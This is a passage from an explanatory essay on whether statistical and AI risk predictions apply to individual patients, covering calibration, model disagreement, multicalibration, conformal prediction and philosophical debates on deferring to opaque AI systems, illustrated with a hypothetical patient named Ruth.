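| Factor present | 200 | 30% | 60 | Offer a statin |
| Factor absent | 800 | 5% | 40 | Do not offer one |

The tool is perfectly calibrated both before and after the split, yet the advice changes for 800 of the 1,000 people. If the threshold were 20%, the advice would change for the other 200 instead, and the mistake would be more serious because people with a 30% risk would have gone without treatment.

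Calibration does not determine how finely a group should be divided. Someone who knew exactly which 100 people would fall ill could give those people a risk of 100% and everyone else 0%, and these ratings would also be perfectly calibrated.

Another measure does tell the ratings apart. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for someone who falls ill and 0 for someone who doesn't. Lower is better. Giving everyone 10% produces a score of 0.09:

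(100 × 0.9² + 900 × 0.1²) ÷ 1,000 = 0.09

The same calculation gives 0.08 after the split and 0 for perfect foresight. A researcher can therefore use the scores to find out which of two sets of ratings is better, but cannot tell from the first set's score of 0.09 alone whether recording another factor would improve the ratings or whether the remaining error is due to chance.

### Does individual risk exist?

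In the example, we would naturally say that the people with the factor had a 30% risk all along, even while the tool gave them 10%. The statistician Philip Dawid asks whether such a statement means anything. His paper *On Individual Risk* (2014) distinguishes two approaches. One starts with frequencies observed in groups and tries to infer the individual's risk from them. The other starts with the individual's risk and works out what we should expect to see in groups.

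*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) illustrates the second approach by defining a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, whether or not anyone can observe them. However, many different sets of individual risks have the same average, and we can't tell from one person's outcome what that person's risk was. Roth and colleagues give the extreme example of two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% probability of rain. In the other, God chose half of the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Weather records would look the same in both worlds.

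The first approach faces the reference class problem, which Dawid illustrates with Karl, a student about to take a statistics examination. We could estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails other examinations, or from how often other students fail statistics. Each estimate is reasonable for someone who has only that information, but the two will usually differ. Neither uses everything we might know, such as how able Karl is compared with other students and how hard statistics is compared with other subjects.

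Dawid explains that it is reasonable to use a group's rate for one member if we know nothing that would make us treat any member differently from another, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. The members do not have to be identical. Before we know anything about the students, we can use the overall failure rate for Karl. Once we learn that he is particularly bright, we can't, although the overall rate has not changed. The same thing happens when Ruth's doctor learns about the radiotherapy.

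Exchangeability also explains what is wrong with the common argument that group figures are too imprecise for individuals. Dawid discusses a 2007 paper in which Hart and colleagues imagine a player who wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, the player should win between 74% and 76% of the time. For a single deal, Hart and colleagues calculated a margin of 12% to 99%. Dawid rejects the calculation because the success rate on a single deal can only be 0% or 100%, and no such interval describes it usefully. The probability of winning the next deal is 75%, because the cards are shuffled and we know of nothing that distinguishes one deal from another. (The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce raised the separate puzzle of why a long-run rate should guide someone who plays only once.) Ruth's difficulty is that, unlike a deal from a well-shuffled pack, she may differ from the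 group in a way that matters.

People act on group figures as if they were personal. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and that she had decided to have both breasts removed. Dawid thinks the figure came from a genetic testing company's website, which listed risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. If so, 87% was the top of a range for a large group of people. Her decision may still have been a good one, because a much lower figure could also have justified it.

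Dawid concludes that individual risk remains a deeply problematic idea but can be useful in practice. The approach that starts with individuals appears to give each person a single value, but only relative to a stated body of information, and usually nobody can compute it. This conclusion is close to Hájek's answer, and it suggests that Ruth's doctor should read the tool's output as "12%, given these inputs" and then ask whether any obtainable fact would move the figure enough to change the advice.

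More information may not remove the uncertainty. In *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine*, Wilkinson, Arnold and colleagues (2020) compare most illness to a throw of two fair dice. We know the exact probability of every total but can't predict the next one. The researchers expect better results from identifying subgroups of patients who respond differently than from trying to predict each person's response.

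### The same patient in different models

Two models that use the same facts about a patient may give her different probabilities. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, measured how large the differences can be. They compared 19 techniques for predicting the ten-year risk of heart and circulatory disease, using the records of 3.66 million patients with no history of it at 391 general practices in England. The techniques included neural networks, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and QRISK3, a statistical model developed from British patient records. All but one of the models used the same predictors. Li and colleagues fitted the new models on three-quarters of the patients and compared the predictions for the rest.

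The models performed almost equally well by the usual measure, with C statistics (closely related to the AUC) of about 0.87. But patients with a QRISK3 risk of about 10% had risks of 2.9% to 9.2% according to one random forest and 2.4% to 7.2% according to one neural network. Of the 223,815 patients with a QRISK3 risk above 7.5%, 57.8% would have fallen below that level with another model.

These figures overstate how much equally good models disagree. Both ranges lie entirely below 10%, which suggests that the machine-learning models shared a bias, and Li and colleagues identified it. Many patients had moved away or died of something else before the ten years were over. Most of the machine-learning software counted them as free of heart disease for the full ten years, so it underestimated the risk. The C statistic could not detect this because it depends only on how a model ranks patients,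 so halving every patient's predicted risk would not change it. *Benchmarking survival machine learning models for 10-year cardiovascular disease risk prediction* reports good calibration for machine-learning methods designed for incomplete follow-up, although some of them did worse at higher risks when the researchers tested them on patients in London.

The comparison by Pate and colleagues is cleaner, because all their models used the same statistical method and allowed for incomplete follow-up. Their first model, for 3.8 million English patients, used the same facts as QRISK2, an earlier version. They then added more in stages, including other illnesses, the calendar year and the region, and finally changed how they filled in missing measurements. The C statistic stayed between 0.86 and 0.87. Among women whose risk was 9% to 10% in the first model, the middle 95% had risks from 4.4% to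 16.3% in the last model. For men, the range was 4.6% to 15.8%.

The calendar year made the most difference. The rate of new heart and circulatory disease fell by about 4% a year during the study, so a model that ignores the date tends to overestimate the risk for today's patients. This part of the disagreement has a right answer, and Pate and colleagues recommend investigating the trend and allowing for it. They could not measure how much more the estimates would have changed if the records had included diet or physical activity.

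### 59,400 models of ovarian cancer

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, tried to find out where such disagreements come from. They separated three sources:

- estimation uncertainty, which arises because developers happen to train a model on one sample of patients and not another;
- model uncertainty, which arises from developers' choices, such as the type of model;
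- applicability uncertainty, which arises because hospitals measure things differently and see different patients.

Barreñada and colleagues used the example of the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, which helps doctors decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist surgeon. They set aside 100 real patients from Leuven in Belgium and estimated each patient's risk with many different models. The models used six facts, including age, the size of the tumour and a blood marker. The researchers combined 33 ways of building a model, 6 ways of defining or completing the data, and 3 hospitals from which the training patients came (Leuven, Rome and Malmö), which made 594 combinations. They trained a model for each combination on each of 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 models. They then repeated this with larger samples, which required synthetic patients that a computer generated to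 resemble the real ones.

The table shows the average spread of estimates for one patient (the width of the middle 95%). It also shows the average share of models whose estimates fell on the opposite side of a 10% treatment threshold from the majority.

| What varied | Patients in each training sample | Average spread for one patient | Models that disagree with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 400 | 22 points | 6% |
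| Training sample only | 10,000 | 4 points | 1% |
| Sample, model, data and hospital | 400 | 46 points | 12% |
| Sample, model, data and hospital | 10,000 | 39 points | 11% |

More data almost eliminated estimation uncertainty but had little effect on other sources of uncertainty. The confidence interval that sometimes accompanies a risk score usually covers only estimation uncertainty, so a developer with data from 10,000 patients could honestly report a narrow interval while a colleague who had made other reasonable choices reported a very different risk for the same woman. For one of the 100 patients, the risk estimates spanned about 98 percentage points.

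With samples of 10,000, the models' average AUC was 0.93, but individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some were too poor for clinical use. Predictions would presumably vary less among the good models alone. But every model used the same six facts, so the study does not include the variation that would come from choosing different ones.

Barreñada and colleagues think doctors should still use such models, because a model can improve results for patients overall even though its estimates for individuals are unreliable. They ask doctors to tell patients about the uncertainty and to consider the model's estimate without being bound by it. Their results also suggest checking whether the advice for a particular patient depends on the choice of model. For some patients every model's estimate fell on the same side of the threshold, while for others the models divided evenly. Advice that stays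 the same under any reasonable model is better supported than advice that depends on a developer's arbitrary choice.

### Calibration within many groups

One response to the problem is to test calibration within many groups instead of across the whole population. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), a page by a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, proposes measuring calibration separately for rare conditions.

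In 2018, Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed a more general method called multicalibration. Developers list a large number of groups, which may overlap, such as women, smokers, people over 60 and women over 60 who smoke. The model's probabilities must match the observed frequencies in every group. If the predictions for one group are too low, an algorithm raises them, then looks for another group with wrong predictions, and continues until it finds none. The amount of data needed grows only modestly with the number of groups. Roth and colleagues report that other researchers have improved medical predictions with this method.

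Multicalibration would have found the error in the example of 1,000 people if somebody had recorded the factor, but it cannot test groups that the data do not identify. It also does little for very small groups. Suppose the records did identify the 20 women in Ruth's risk band who had chest radiotherapy as children, 6 of whom fell ill. With so few women, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 54%. The tool's figure of 12% is at the edge of that range, but a cautious researcher might leave it unchanged.

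### Reconciling two models

Multicalibration also allows two models to pass every test and still disagree about many people. Roth and colleagues offer a procedure for this situation, which uses the disagreement itself to find out which model is wrong. It works as follows:

1. Find everyone for whom the two models' probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount.
2. Divide these people into those for whom the first model gives the higher risk and those for whom the second does.
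3. In at least one of these two groups, compare each model's average prediction with the share of people who actually fell ill. The averages differ, so both models cannot be right.
4. Shift the predictions of the model that was wrong so that they are correct on average in that group, and start again.

Model A gives each of the 1,000 people a 10% probability. Model B uses the new factor and gives 30% to 200 of them and 5% to the other 800. Among the 200, Model A predicts 20 cases and Model B predicts 60, and 60 occur. Model A is therefore wrong for this group, and raising its predictions for them to 30% lowers its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.082. In the second round, Model A's 10% turns out to be too high for the other 800. Lowering it to 5% reduces the score to 0.08, and the two models then agree.

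Each correction reduces one model's squared error by at least a certain amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the procedure eventually ends. When it does, the models agree closely about almost everyone. Roth and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate models that disagree substantially cannot both be as good as the data allow. If that is right, much of the disagreement found by Li, Pate, Barreñada and their colleagues is avoidable, at least where the parties accept the same data. Barreñada's models came from three hospitals with different patients, so someone would first have to decide which hospital's patients to test them on.

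Roth and colleagues say that they promise agreement, not truth. If neither model uses the radiotherapy, both may give Ruth 12%, and the procedure will find nothing wrong. They reply to a similar worry that anyone who thinks a detail is missing can add it to the data, and that their results would hold even if the records included the position of every molecule in a person's body. This is true mathematically, but someone first has to suspect that the detail matters, as with the enzyme.

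"Almost everybody" still excludes some people. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, a man called Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people about whom the models still disagree. The researchers cannot say what his true probability is. But because there are few people like him, a hospital or court can refer such cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person. This is a practical form of case-specific assurance, since the disagreement shows which cases need more attention. However, this method would not identify Ruth's case if both models gave her the same wrong figure.

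### Conformal prediction

Another approach is to report a range of answers with a guarantee that the range will usually contain the right one. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, does this for almost any model, including a bad one. Imagine a hospital that wants to predict how long patients will stay after a hip operation:

1. Developers train a model on past patients.
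2. They apply it to 99 other patients and record the size of each error in days.
3. They arrange the 99 errors in order and take the 90th smallest, which is, say, 4 days.
4. For a new patient the model predicts 6 days, so the hospital reports a range of 2 to 10 days.

If the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99 patients, her error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the 100. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no more than 4 days and her stay falls within the range. If the task were to name a disease, the method would give a list of possible diagnoses instead of a range. A poor model makes the range wider or the list longer, but the 90% guarantee still holds.

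The guarantee is an average over all the patients who might arrive. Suppose 5% of patients live alone and always stay more than ten days longer than the model predicts, because they have to wait for someone to arrange care at home. The range never includes their actual stay. If it does so for the other 95% of patients about 94.7% of the time, the overall figure is:

0.95 × 94.7% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 90%

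The hospital has met its 90% guarantee, even though the range is always wrong for one patient in twenty. If it has thought to record who lives alone, and has enough of those patients, it can repeat steps 2 to 4 for them separately and give them their own 90% guarantee.

A 90% guarantee for each patient, given everything recorded about that patient, would be better, but earlier work by Vovk and others showed that this is impossible in any useful form. If the records include a continuous measurement, so that no two patients are exactly alike, a method that guaranteed this for every possible pattern in the data would have to give ranges of infinite average length.

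Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and colleagues asked whether a weaker promise was possible, in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021). They considered methods that guarantee 90% coverage in every group, however defined, that makes up at least a given share of the population. One crude way to do this is to make the ranges so wide that they hardly ever fail. For groups of at least 5%, the ranges must include the right answer for 99.5% of all patients. Out of 10,000 patients they then fail for 50, and even if all 50 belong to the same group of 500, the ranges are still right for 90% of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this. In general, if a is the permitted rate of failure in each group and d is the smallest share of the population that a group can have, the ranges must be about as wide as those with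 an overall coverage of:

1 − a × d

If the promise had to hold for a group as small as Ruth's, which was 20 women in 10,000, the overall coverage would have to be 99.98%. A range with that much coverage would usually be too wide to help anyone make a decision.

The theorem applies to methods that assume nothing about how the outcome depends on the facts, but doctors often know something about this. If they have good grounds to think that heart damage increases gradually with the dose of radiation, then records of people with slightly higher and lower doses than Ruth's are evidence about her, and the range can be narrower. So a useful guarantee for one patient has to rest partly on scientific knowledge that the data alone do not supply, and that knowledge is itself conditional.

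### Purely statistical evidence

The probability in all these methods comes from data about other people, and some philosophers think this makes it the wrong kind of evidence for a decision about an individual. The argument began in the philosophy of law. In a standard example, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one stood aside. If a prosecutor charges one of the 100 at random, the probability of guilt is 99%, but most people think a court should not convict him on that basis. Many of them would convict on the word of an eyewitness, although eyewitnesses are wrong more than 1% of the time.

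A common explanation is that the eyewitness's statement depends on what the accused man did. If he had stood aside, the witness would probably have said so, whereas the figure of 99% would have been the same. Philosophers call evidence like the 99% purely statistical. (Courts have had to rule on group data in real cases too.)

Sune Holm of the University of Copenhagen applies this work to medicine in *Data-driven decisions about individual patients* (2023). He argues that a certain type of medical AI relies on purely statistical evidence, which raises the question of whether using it to allocate health resources is appropriate. If his argument is sound, he writes, doctors may need to radically rethink how they use both common types of AI and statistical evidence in general.

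The argument has some force when a hospital has to ration treatment. A patient refused treatment because people like her tend to do badly could reasonably complain that nobody had looked at her own condition. The argument applies better to an input like QRISK3's deprivation score, which reflects the area where a patient lives and would be the same whatever the state of her arteries. It applies less well to high blood pressure, which doctors measure in the patient herself and which helps cause cardiovascular disease.

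One objection is that all medical evidence is partly statistical. A scan of Ruth's coronary arteries would depend on her own condition, just as the eyewitness's statement depends on what the prisoner did. But to advise her, the doctor would still have to know how often such scans are wrong, how many people with that much narrowing go on to have heart attacks, and how many of them a drug helps. These figures all come from other patients, and a doctor who refused to act on them could hardly prescribe anything.

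Courts also differ from doctors in asking about something that has already happened and may have left traces, such as a witness's memory. Ruth's heart attack, if she has one, will be in the future, so her doctor cannot examine any trace of it. At most, the doctor can look for evidence of the process that might lead to it, which the scan would provide. But the doctor's reason for ordering the scan may itself be a fact about a group, such as what chest radiotherapy does to children's hearts.

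## Whether an AI system can be relied on as an expert

Before ordering a scan, Ruth's doctor might ask a cardiologist about her 12%. The doctor would usually be right to accept the cardiologist's opinion, even without being able to follow all the reasoning behind it. Some philosophers think people may rely on an AI adviser for a similar reason, even if nobody can follow how it gets from the facts to its output. Philosophers call such a system opaque, or a black box.

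Suppose the hospital replaces Ruth's risk tool with a neural network trained on whole medical records. The network has predicted heart disease accurately in thousands of new patients, and it gives Ruth a risk of 12%. Her records mention the radiotherapy, but nobody can tell whether it affected the figure. A theory about relying on AI is useful to Ruth's doctor only if it helps in this situation, where the network is generally accurate but may not be accurate for Ruth.

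### Experts, authorities and instruments

An expert is someone who knows much more about a field than most people do. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) distinguishes experts from epistemic authorities. An epistemic authority for someone is a source whose judgment that person has reason to adopt because the source is better placed to find the answer. Authority is therefore relative to a person. A second-year medical student who is not an expert may still be an authority on antibiotics for her grandfather, and a leading cardiologist may have no authority for another leading cardiologist.

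Lange uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, under which an authority must be better placed than the other person, and able and prepared to help. The other person must also correctly believe this. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), patients usually base that belief on a clinician's training and experience, whereas trust in a machine depends on its design, its calibration and users' confidence that it works.

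Philosophers disagree about whether an authority needs a mind. Alvin Goldman holds that it must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgments. Rico Hauswald thinks it only has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, and Lange agrees. On Hauswald's view, an AI system can be an authority without believing anything.

A scientific instrument is anything that scientists use to detect, measure or calculate. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) counts computer simulations and statistical techniques as instruments along with physical devices. A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands as it warms, and a simulation works by carrying out a procedure based on a theory. In both cases, users can base their confidence on how the instrument works as well as on its past results. Knowing how it works is useful in unusual conditions. Mercury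 freezes at about −39 °C, so someone who knows how the thermometer works will not use it on a colder night, however accurate it has been.

### The analogy with human experts

The philosopher Amber Ross gives the fullest version of the argument from human experts to AI. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, starts from a paper of 1985 in which John Hardwig argued that a layperson can have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons, without knowing what the expert's reasons are. She takes three conditions from Hardwig:

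- the layperson has not done the reasoning that the expert has done;
- the layperson is not capable of doing it;
- the layperson cannot assess the expert's evidence or see how it supports the conclusion.

When all three are true, the layperson has better reason to believe the expert's judgment than their own. A patient would need something like a doctor's training to follow the doctor's reasoning completely.

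Patients can trust a doctor they have never met because institutions check doctors' competence, license them and sometimes take the licence away. It also helps that independent experts usually agree, and that a layperson can follow the majority when a few do not. Ross argues that none of this requires the expert to be human. Certifying bodies could approve opaque AI systems for particular uses, and researchers could build several systems with different designs and training data and see whether they reach the same decision. She thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, so they could accept other evidence instead.

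Ross would still forbid many uses. If a decision could seriously affect someone's welfare, she would consider an opaque system only where no transparent process could do the task equally well. The benefits of success would also have to outweigh both the harm from failing and the harm from leaving the task undone. The neural network in Ruth's hospital might not qualify, since neural networks ranked patients hardly any better than ordinary statistical models in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

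Certifying AI is also harder than certifying doctors, because the professions have had a long time to find out which of their methods work. Ross suggests, very tentatively, that the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, might stand in for years of experience. This seems a poor substitute, since a hundred passes through the same records provide no evidence about patients who are not in them.

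Suppose, however, that the network has passed every test Ross could ask for. She quotes Marco Ribeiro and colleagues' distinction between trusting a model to behave reasonably in use and trusting one prediction enough to act on it. A certificate supports trust in the model, as do the other things that Ross says make a diagnostic tool trustworthy, such as its overall accuracy and the breadth of its data. Agreement between several networks is more specific to Ruth, because her doctor can check whether they agree about her. But, like the models that Roth and colleagues reconcile, they may all give the same wrong figure. Ross would keep people involved to make "case-specific value-judgments", but whether the network took the radiotherapy into account is a question of fact.

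### Opaque to the patient or to everyone

The French philosopher Éloïse Boisseau rejects the analogy between human experts and AI systems. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), she disputes the claim that both are black boxes and that non-experts can therefore give them the same blind trust. In her talk *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to describing AI systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses", as if they were already experts.

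There is a good reason not to trust an AI system as we trust a human expert merely because both are opaque to us. Ruth may be unable to follow a cardiologist's reasoning, but other cardiologists can follow it and find mistakes, and so could the examiners who passed the cardiologist. As Ross herself says, there may be nobody who understands how each fact contributes to a complex neural network's prediction. Engineers can print out every weight in the network, but they can't tell from the weights what it does with radiotherapy. Ruth doesn't have to trust the cardiologist blindly either, because she can ask whether the radiotherapy makes a difference, and the cardiologist is answerable for the reply.

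Koskinen raises a similar problem for scientists in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*. On a widely accepted view, scientists may use results they can't personally check because they trust colleagues who understand how those results came about. If a system is too complex for anyone to understand, scientists have no such colleague to trust.

*Of Opaque Oracles* replies with the example of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Nobody understands everything it learned in training, but the paper argues that scientists can still rely on it in a given context if trustworthy researchers have properly tested its reliability there. This is a convincing answer for proteins, since researchers can measure a protein's shape in a laboratory and compare it with the prediction. But nobody can measure Ruth's ten-year risk, and testing the network on other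 patients doesn't settle whether her case falls within the context in which it is reliable.

In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue that Boisseau's objections to the analogy fail, and that it was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They add that an AI system may be a new kind of case in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

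If they are right about the aim of the analogy, many differences between people and machines stop mattering. Ruth's doctor may have reason to adopt the network's figure even though it has no beliefs and never went to medical school. But an authority must be better placed to judge than the person who defers to it. The network may well be better placed than the doctor to judge the risk of heart disease among women in their fifties, but it may be worse placed to judge Ruth's risk, because the doctor knows about the radiotherapy and the network may not have used it. Treating the network as an authority rather than an expert therefore doesn't settle whether the doctor should rely on its figure for Ruth.

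Ian Bell's master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), offers a way to tell which parts of the analogy hold. Bell recommends treating an AI system as if it were a human being giving testimony, in the way that scientists use a model that resembles its object in some respects. An inference from the model is sound only if the model and its object are alike in the respects the inference depends on. Bell reads Ross's argument as an example of this method. Ross's point about testing holds, because people can test a network just as they can test a doctor. But Ruth's doctor would be wrong to reason that the network would have mentioned the radiotherapy if it were important. A careful cardiologist would have mentioned it, but the network's designers may have given it no way to do so.

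### Expertise and understanding

In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine deny that accuracy can make an AI system an expert. They use virtue epistemology, a theory that explains knowledge through the abilities of the person who has it. On this account, an expert must understand the field and show certain intellectual abilities, and AI systems do neither. They also deny that a system's high accuracy obliges people to rely on its predictions. An earlier version of the paper left open whether language models might one day have a form of epistemic authority.

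Understanding is most useful in unusual cases. A cardiologist who knows how radiation damages arteries can work out what to look for in a patient unlike any they have treated. A network that has learned only which patterns tend to come before heart disease has less to go on when the pattern is new. However, a language model may explain radiation damage correctly when asked. If it also applied that explanation reliably to new patients, Ruth would have little reason to care whether it understood the subject.

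Ferrario and colleagues propose that a person who uses an AI system well can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which may be both an expert and an authority. On this view, patients should trust the doctor and the system together. This resembles McCarthy's remark that the physician supplies the common sense. In Ruth's case, the doctor would supply the knowledge that chest radiation harms the heart.

But to combine that knowledge with the network's figure, the doctor must know what the figure already includes. A tool like PREVENT does not take radiotherapy as an input, so the doctor can treat 12% as too low. The network may have already used the radiotherapy, so the doctor cannot tell whether raising its figure would correct an omission or count the same fact twice. An opaque system that receives more facts can therefore be harder to correct than a simple one.

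### Thermometers and neural networks

Duede argues that neural networks aren't instruments either. Treating them as instruments might seem better because nobody expects an instrument, such as a thermometer, to understand what it measures. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, and asks what justifies this reliance.

In his view, past accuracy is not enough. Developers usually test a network on a random sample of cases from the same source as its training data. Several networks can do equally well on this test and then behave differently in use, because they may have learned different patterns that the test does not distinguish. A rare kind of case may also be missing from the test, but many fields have so many rare kinds that a system in regular use will often encounter one. In a heart clinic, these include survivors of childhood cancer and patients with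 rare inherited diseases or unusual combinations of drugs.

Scientists can trust a thermometer even where its track record is limited, because they know how it works. They can rarely use a neural network's workings to predict when it will fail, so they lack this reason to trust it. Duede argues that their reasons for trusting expert colleagues do not apply to neural networks either, and he concludes that relying on AI needs a new kind of justification.

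*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) reports that the philosopher Paul Humphreys compared early neural networks with Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an answer by running many random trials. Physicists have long found some of these simulations useful even though they could not follow the calculations in detail, so opacity does not make a method worthless. But physicists normally choose the equations that a simulation runs, whereas a neural network learns patterns that nobody chose.

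Duede also sets aside cases in which opacity does no harm because people can check the output themselves, as when a network picks out galaxies in images. A scan of Ruth's coronary arteries would be a partial check on the network's 12% figure.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should treat opaque AI as it treats such drugs. As Ratti and Zuchowski set out his argument in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, knowledge about drugs consists largely of associations between a treatment and a benefit, often with little theory behind them, and how a drug works may be unknown. Machine learning has the same features. Randomised trials can establish that a drug works despite these gaps, so trials should be able to do the same for AI.

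Arguments of this kind belong to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, a form of this view, for medical AI. They argue that evidence such as testing and a history of successful use can justify belief in an algorithm's output even when no one can follow the calculation. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* calls this approach the main competitor to transparency. Computational reliabilism does not imply that hospitals could do without doctors. In a commentary on Durán and Jongsma's paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute agrees with them that medical AI should not replace physicians.

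Philosophers also disagree about whether people can appropriately trust AI that nobody can explain. Sam Baron claims they can if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so, while Fan replies that opacity makes such systems unsuitable objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

Researchers have begun to run the trials that London's argument requires. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one from 2023 with 80,033 women who attended breast cancer screening. The trial's researchers randomly assigned each woman's X-rays either to two human readers or to one human reader with an AI system. The early results showed similar rates of cancer detection in the two groups and much less work for the staff who used AI. This is strong evidence for using the system with a human reader in a similar screening programme, but it would not justify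 using the AI alone.

Ratti and Zuchowski think London's comparison between drugs and machine learning needs correcting, because the features the two share do not explain why trials work for drugs. We know from experience that trials work for drugs, but it does not follow that they will work for everything else that is opaque. They propose using the comparison as a source of methods to develop and test. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem and so gave biologists coding schemes to try. They then rebuild the case for AI on reliabilist grounds, so they correct London more than they oppose him.

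They also describe failures that a trial may not prevent. A network can learn a shortcut, such as relying on a mark that happened to accompany the disease in the training images but has nothing to do with it. The disease can also change, as COVID-19 did. A system that learned to recognise COVID-19 by loss of smell would become less accurate once fewer patients had that symptom. Staff who do not know which symptoms the system uses would find it hard to predict this.

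In Ruth's case, the comparison with drugs gives less support for relying on the neural network than it first seems to. A trial gives only an average result, which can mislead, as in the enzyme example. Doctors deal with this partly through contraindications, which are reasons not to give a drug to a particular patient. They can often identify these without knowing why the drug works. If the kidneys remove a drug from the body, for instance, a doctor can expect it to build up in someone whose kidneys are failing. Doctors have no similar way to suspect which patients the neural network may be wrong about unless someone has tested it on groups such as cancer survivors.

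Reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the generality problem. The process that produced Ruth's 12% can be described as "the network predicting heart disease", which is reliable, or as "the network predicting heart disease in women who had chest radiotherapy as children", which may not be. Whether the figure is justified depends on which description the reliabilist chooses, just as a probability depends on the choice of reference class. The narrower description seems more relevant to Ruth, but no one has measured how reliable the network is for such women.

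### What a doctor loses

Other critics accept that an opaque system may be reliable but question whether a doctor who uses it gains knowledge. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The prediction is correct, and the doctor has evidence that the system is reliable. They argue that the doctor still does not know whether the cancer will return, because AI systems sometimes malfunction, the doctor cannot check this output, and the stakes are high. In their view, the doctor's belief is true by luck, and a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge.

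They base this on a safety condition, under which someone knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. In their version, this is judged from the doctor's own perspective. Suppose a ward has a hundred identical thermometers, one of them broken. A nurse who picks up a working one reads the right temperature, but for all the nurse can tell, it might be the broken one.

This standard may be too strict. Doctors seldom check a laboratory's blood results either, and most people would say that those results give doctors knowledge. However, a laboratory regularly tests its machines on samples with known values, and a doctor surprised by a result can send blood to another laboratory. Rerunning the network on Ruth's records would probably produce 12% again, whether or not that figure was right.

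Even if Schmidt and colleagues are right about knowledge, a doctor can be justified in acting without it, just as people can sensibly cancel a picnic when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. Schmidt and colleagues' argument also applies to every patient whom the doctor assesses with the system, including those with nothing unusual in their history. It is therefore a reason for caution in general, but not for more caution with Ruth than with other patients.

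An explanation from the system may not restore what the doctor has lost. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, published by CNIL, the French data protection authority, warns that a system can give a misleading justification for a correct suggestion, which may lead the user to reject the suggestion. It notes that developers can also learn about a system by studying how it behaves, without examining its internal workings.

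### Replacing the doctor's reasons or adding to them

Even if the network is an authority, the doctor still has to decide how much weight to give it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word should replace a person's own evidence. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces her view to Joseph Raz's "Pre-emption Thesis" and notes that it has attracted criticism. Lange calls the corresponding view of AI "AI Preemptionism". The main argument for it is that if the system is right more often than the doctor, adding the doctor's judgment risks making the result worse.

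Lange rejects this view because an authority can miss something that the other person knows. He thinks the danger is greater with AI than with human experts, because users who hear how accurate a system is may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. An AI system also shows no hesitation that might warn them. He proposes that the output should count as one reason among the user's others. The user should normally defer to a system that has earned authority, but should withhold or reconsider in four situations:

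- the question lies outside the field in which researchers have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last of these fits Ruth. Her doctor knows about the radiotherapy but can't tell whether the network took it into account, so it is at least plausible that the network did not. Of those in this debate, Lange gives the doctor the most definite instruction, which is to stop deferring to the network and look further.

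An invented example shows how following the instruction can improve the advice for some patients and worsen it for others. Out of 1,000 patients, 980 are ordinary and 20 have a decisive fact that the system ignores. The system gives the right advice to 882 of the ordinary patients (90%) and 2 of the other 20 (10%). The doctor alone would be right for 80% of each group.

| What the doctor does | Patients who get the right advice |
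|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 800 |
| Always follows the system | 884 |
| Overrules it only for the 20 unusual patients | 898 |
| Overrules it for those 20 and, by mistake, for 140 ordinary patients | 884 |

Overruling the system in the right 20 cases helps 14 more patients than always following it. A doctor who also mistakes 140 ordinary patients for exceptions loses the whole benefit, and one who makes more such mistakes does worse than if they had always deferred. Lange's rule therefore depends on how well doctors recognise real exceptions, which is an empirical question. Studies have often found that statistical rules do better than experts. Too little scrutiny is also harmful. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged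 with the reasoning.

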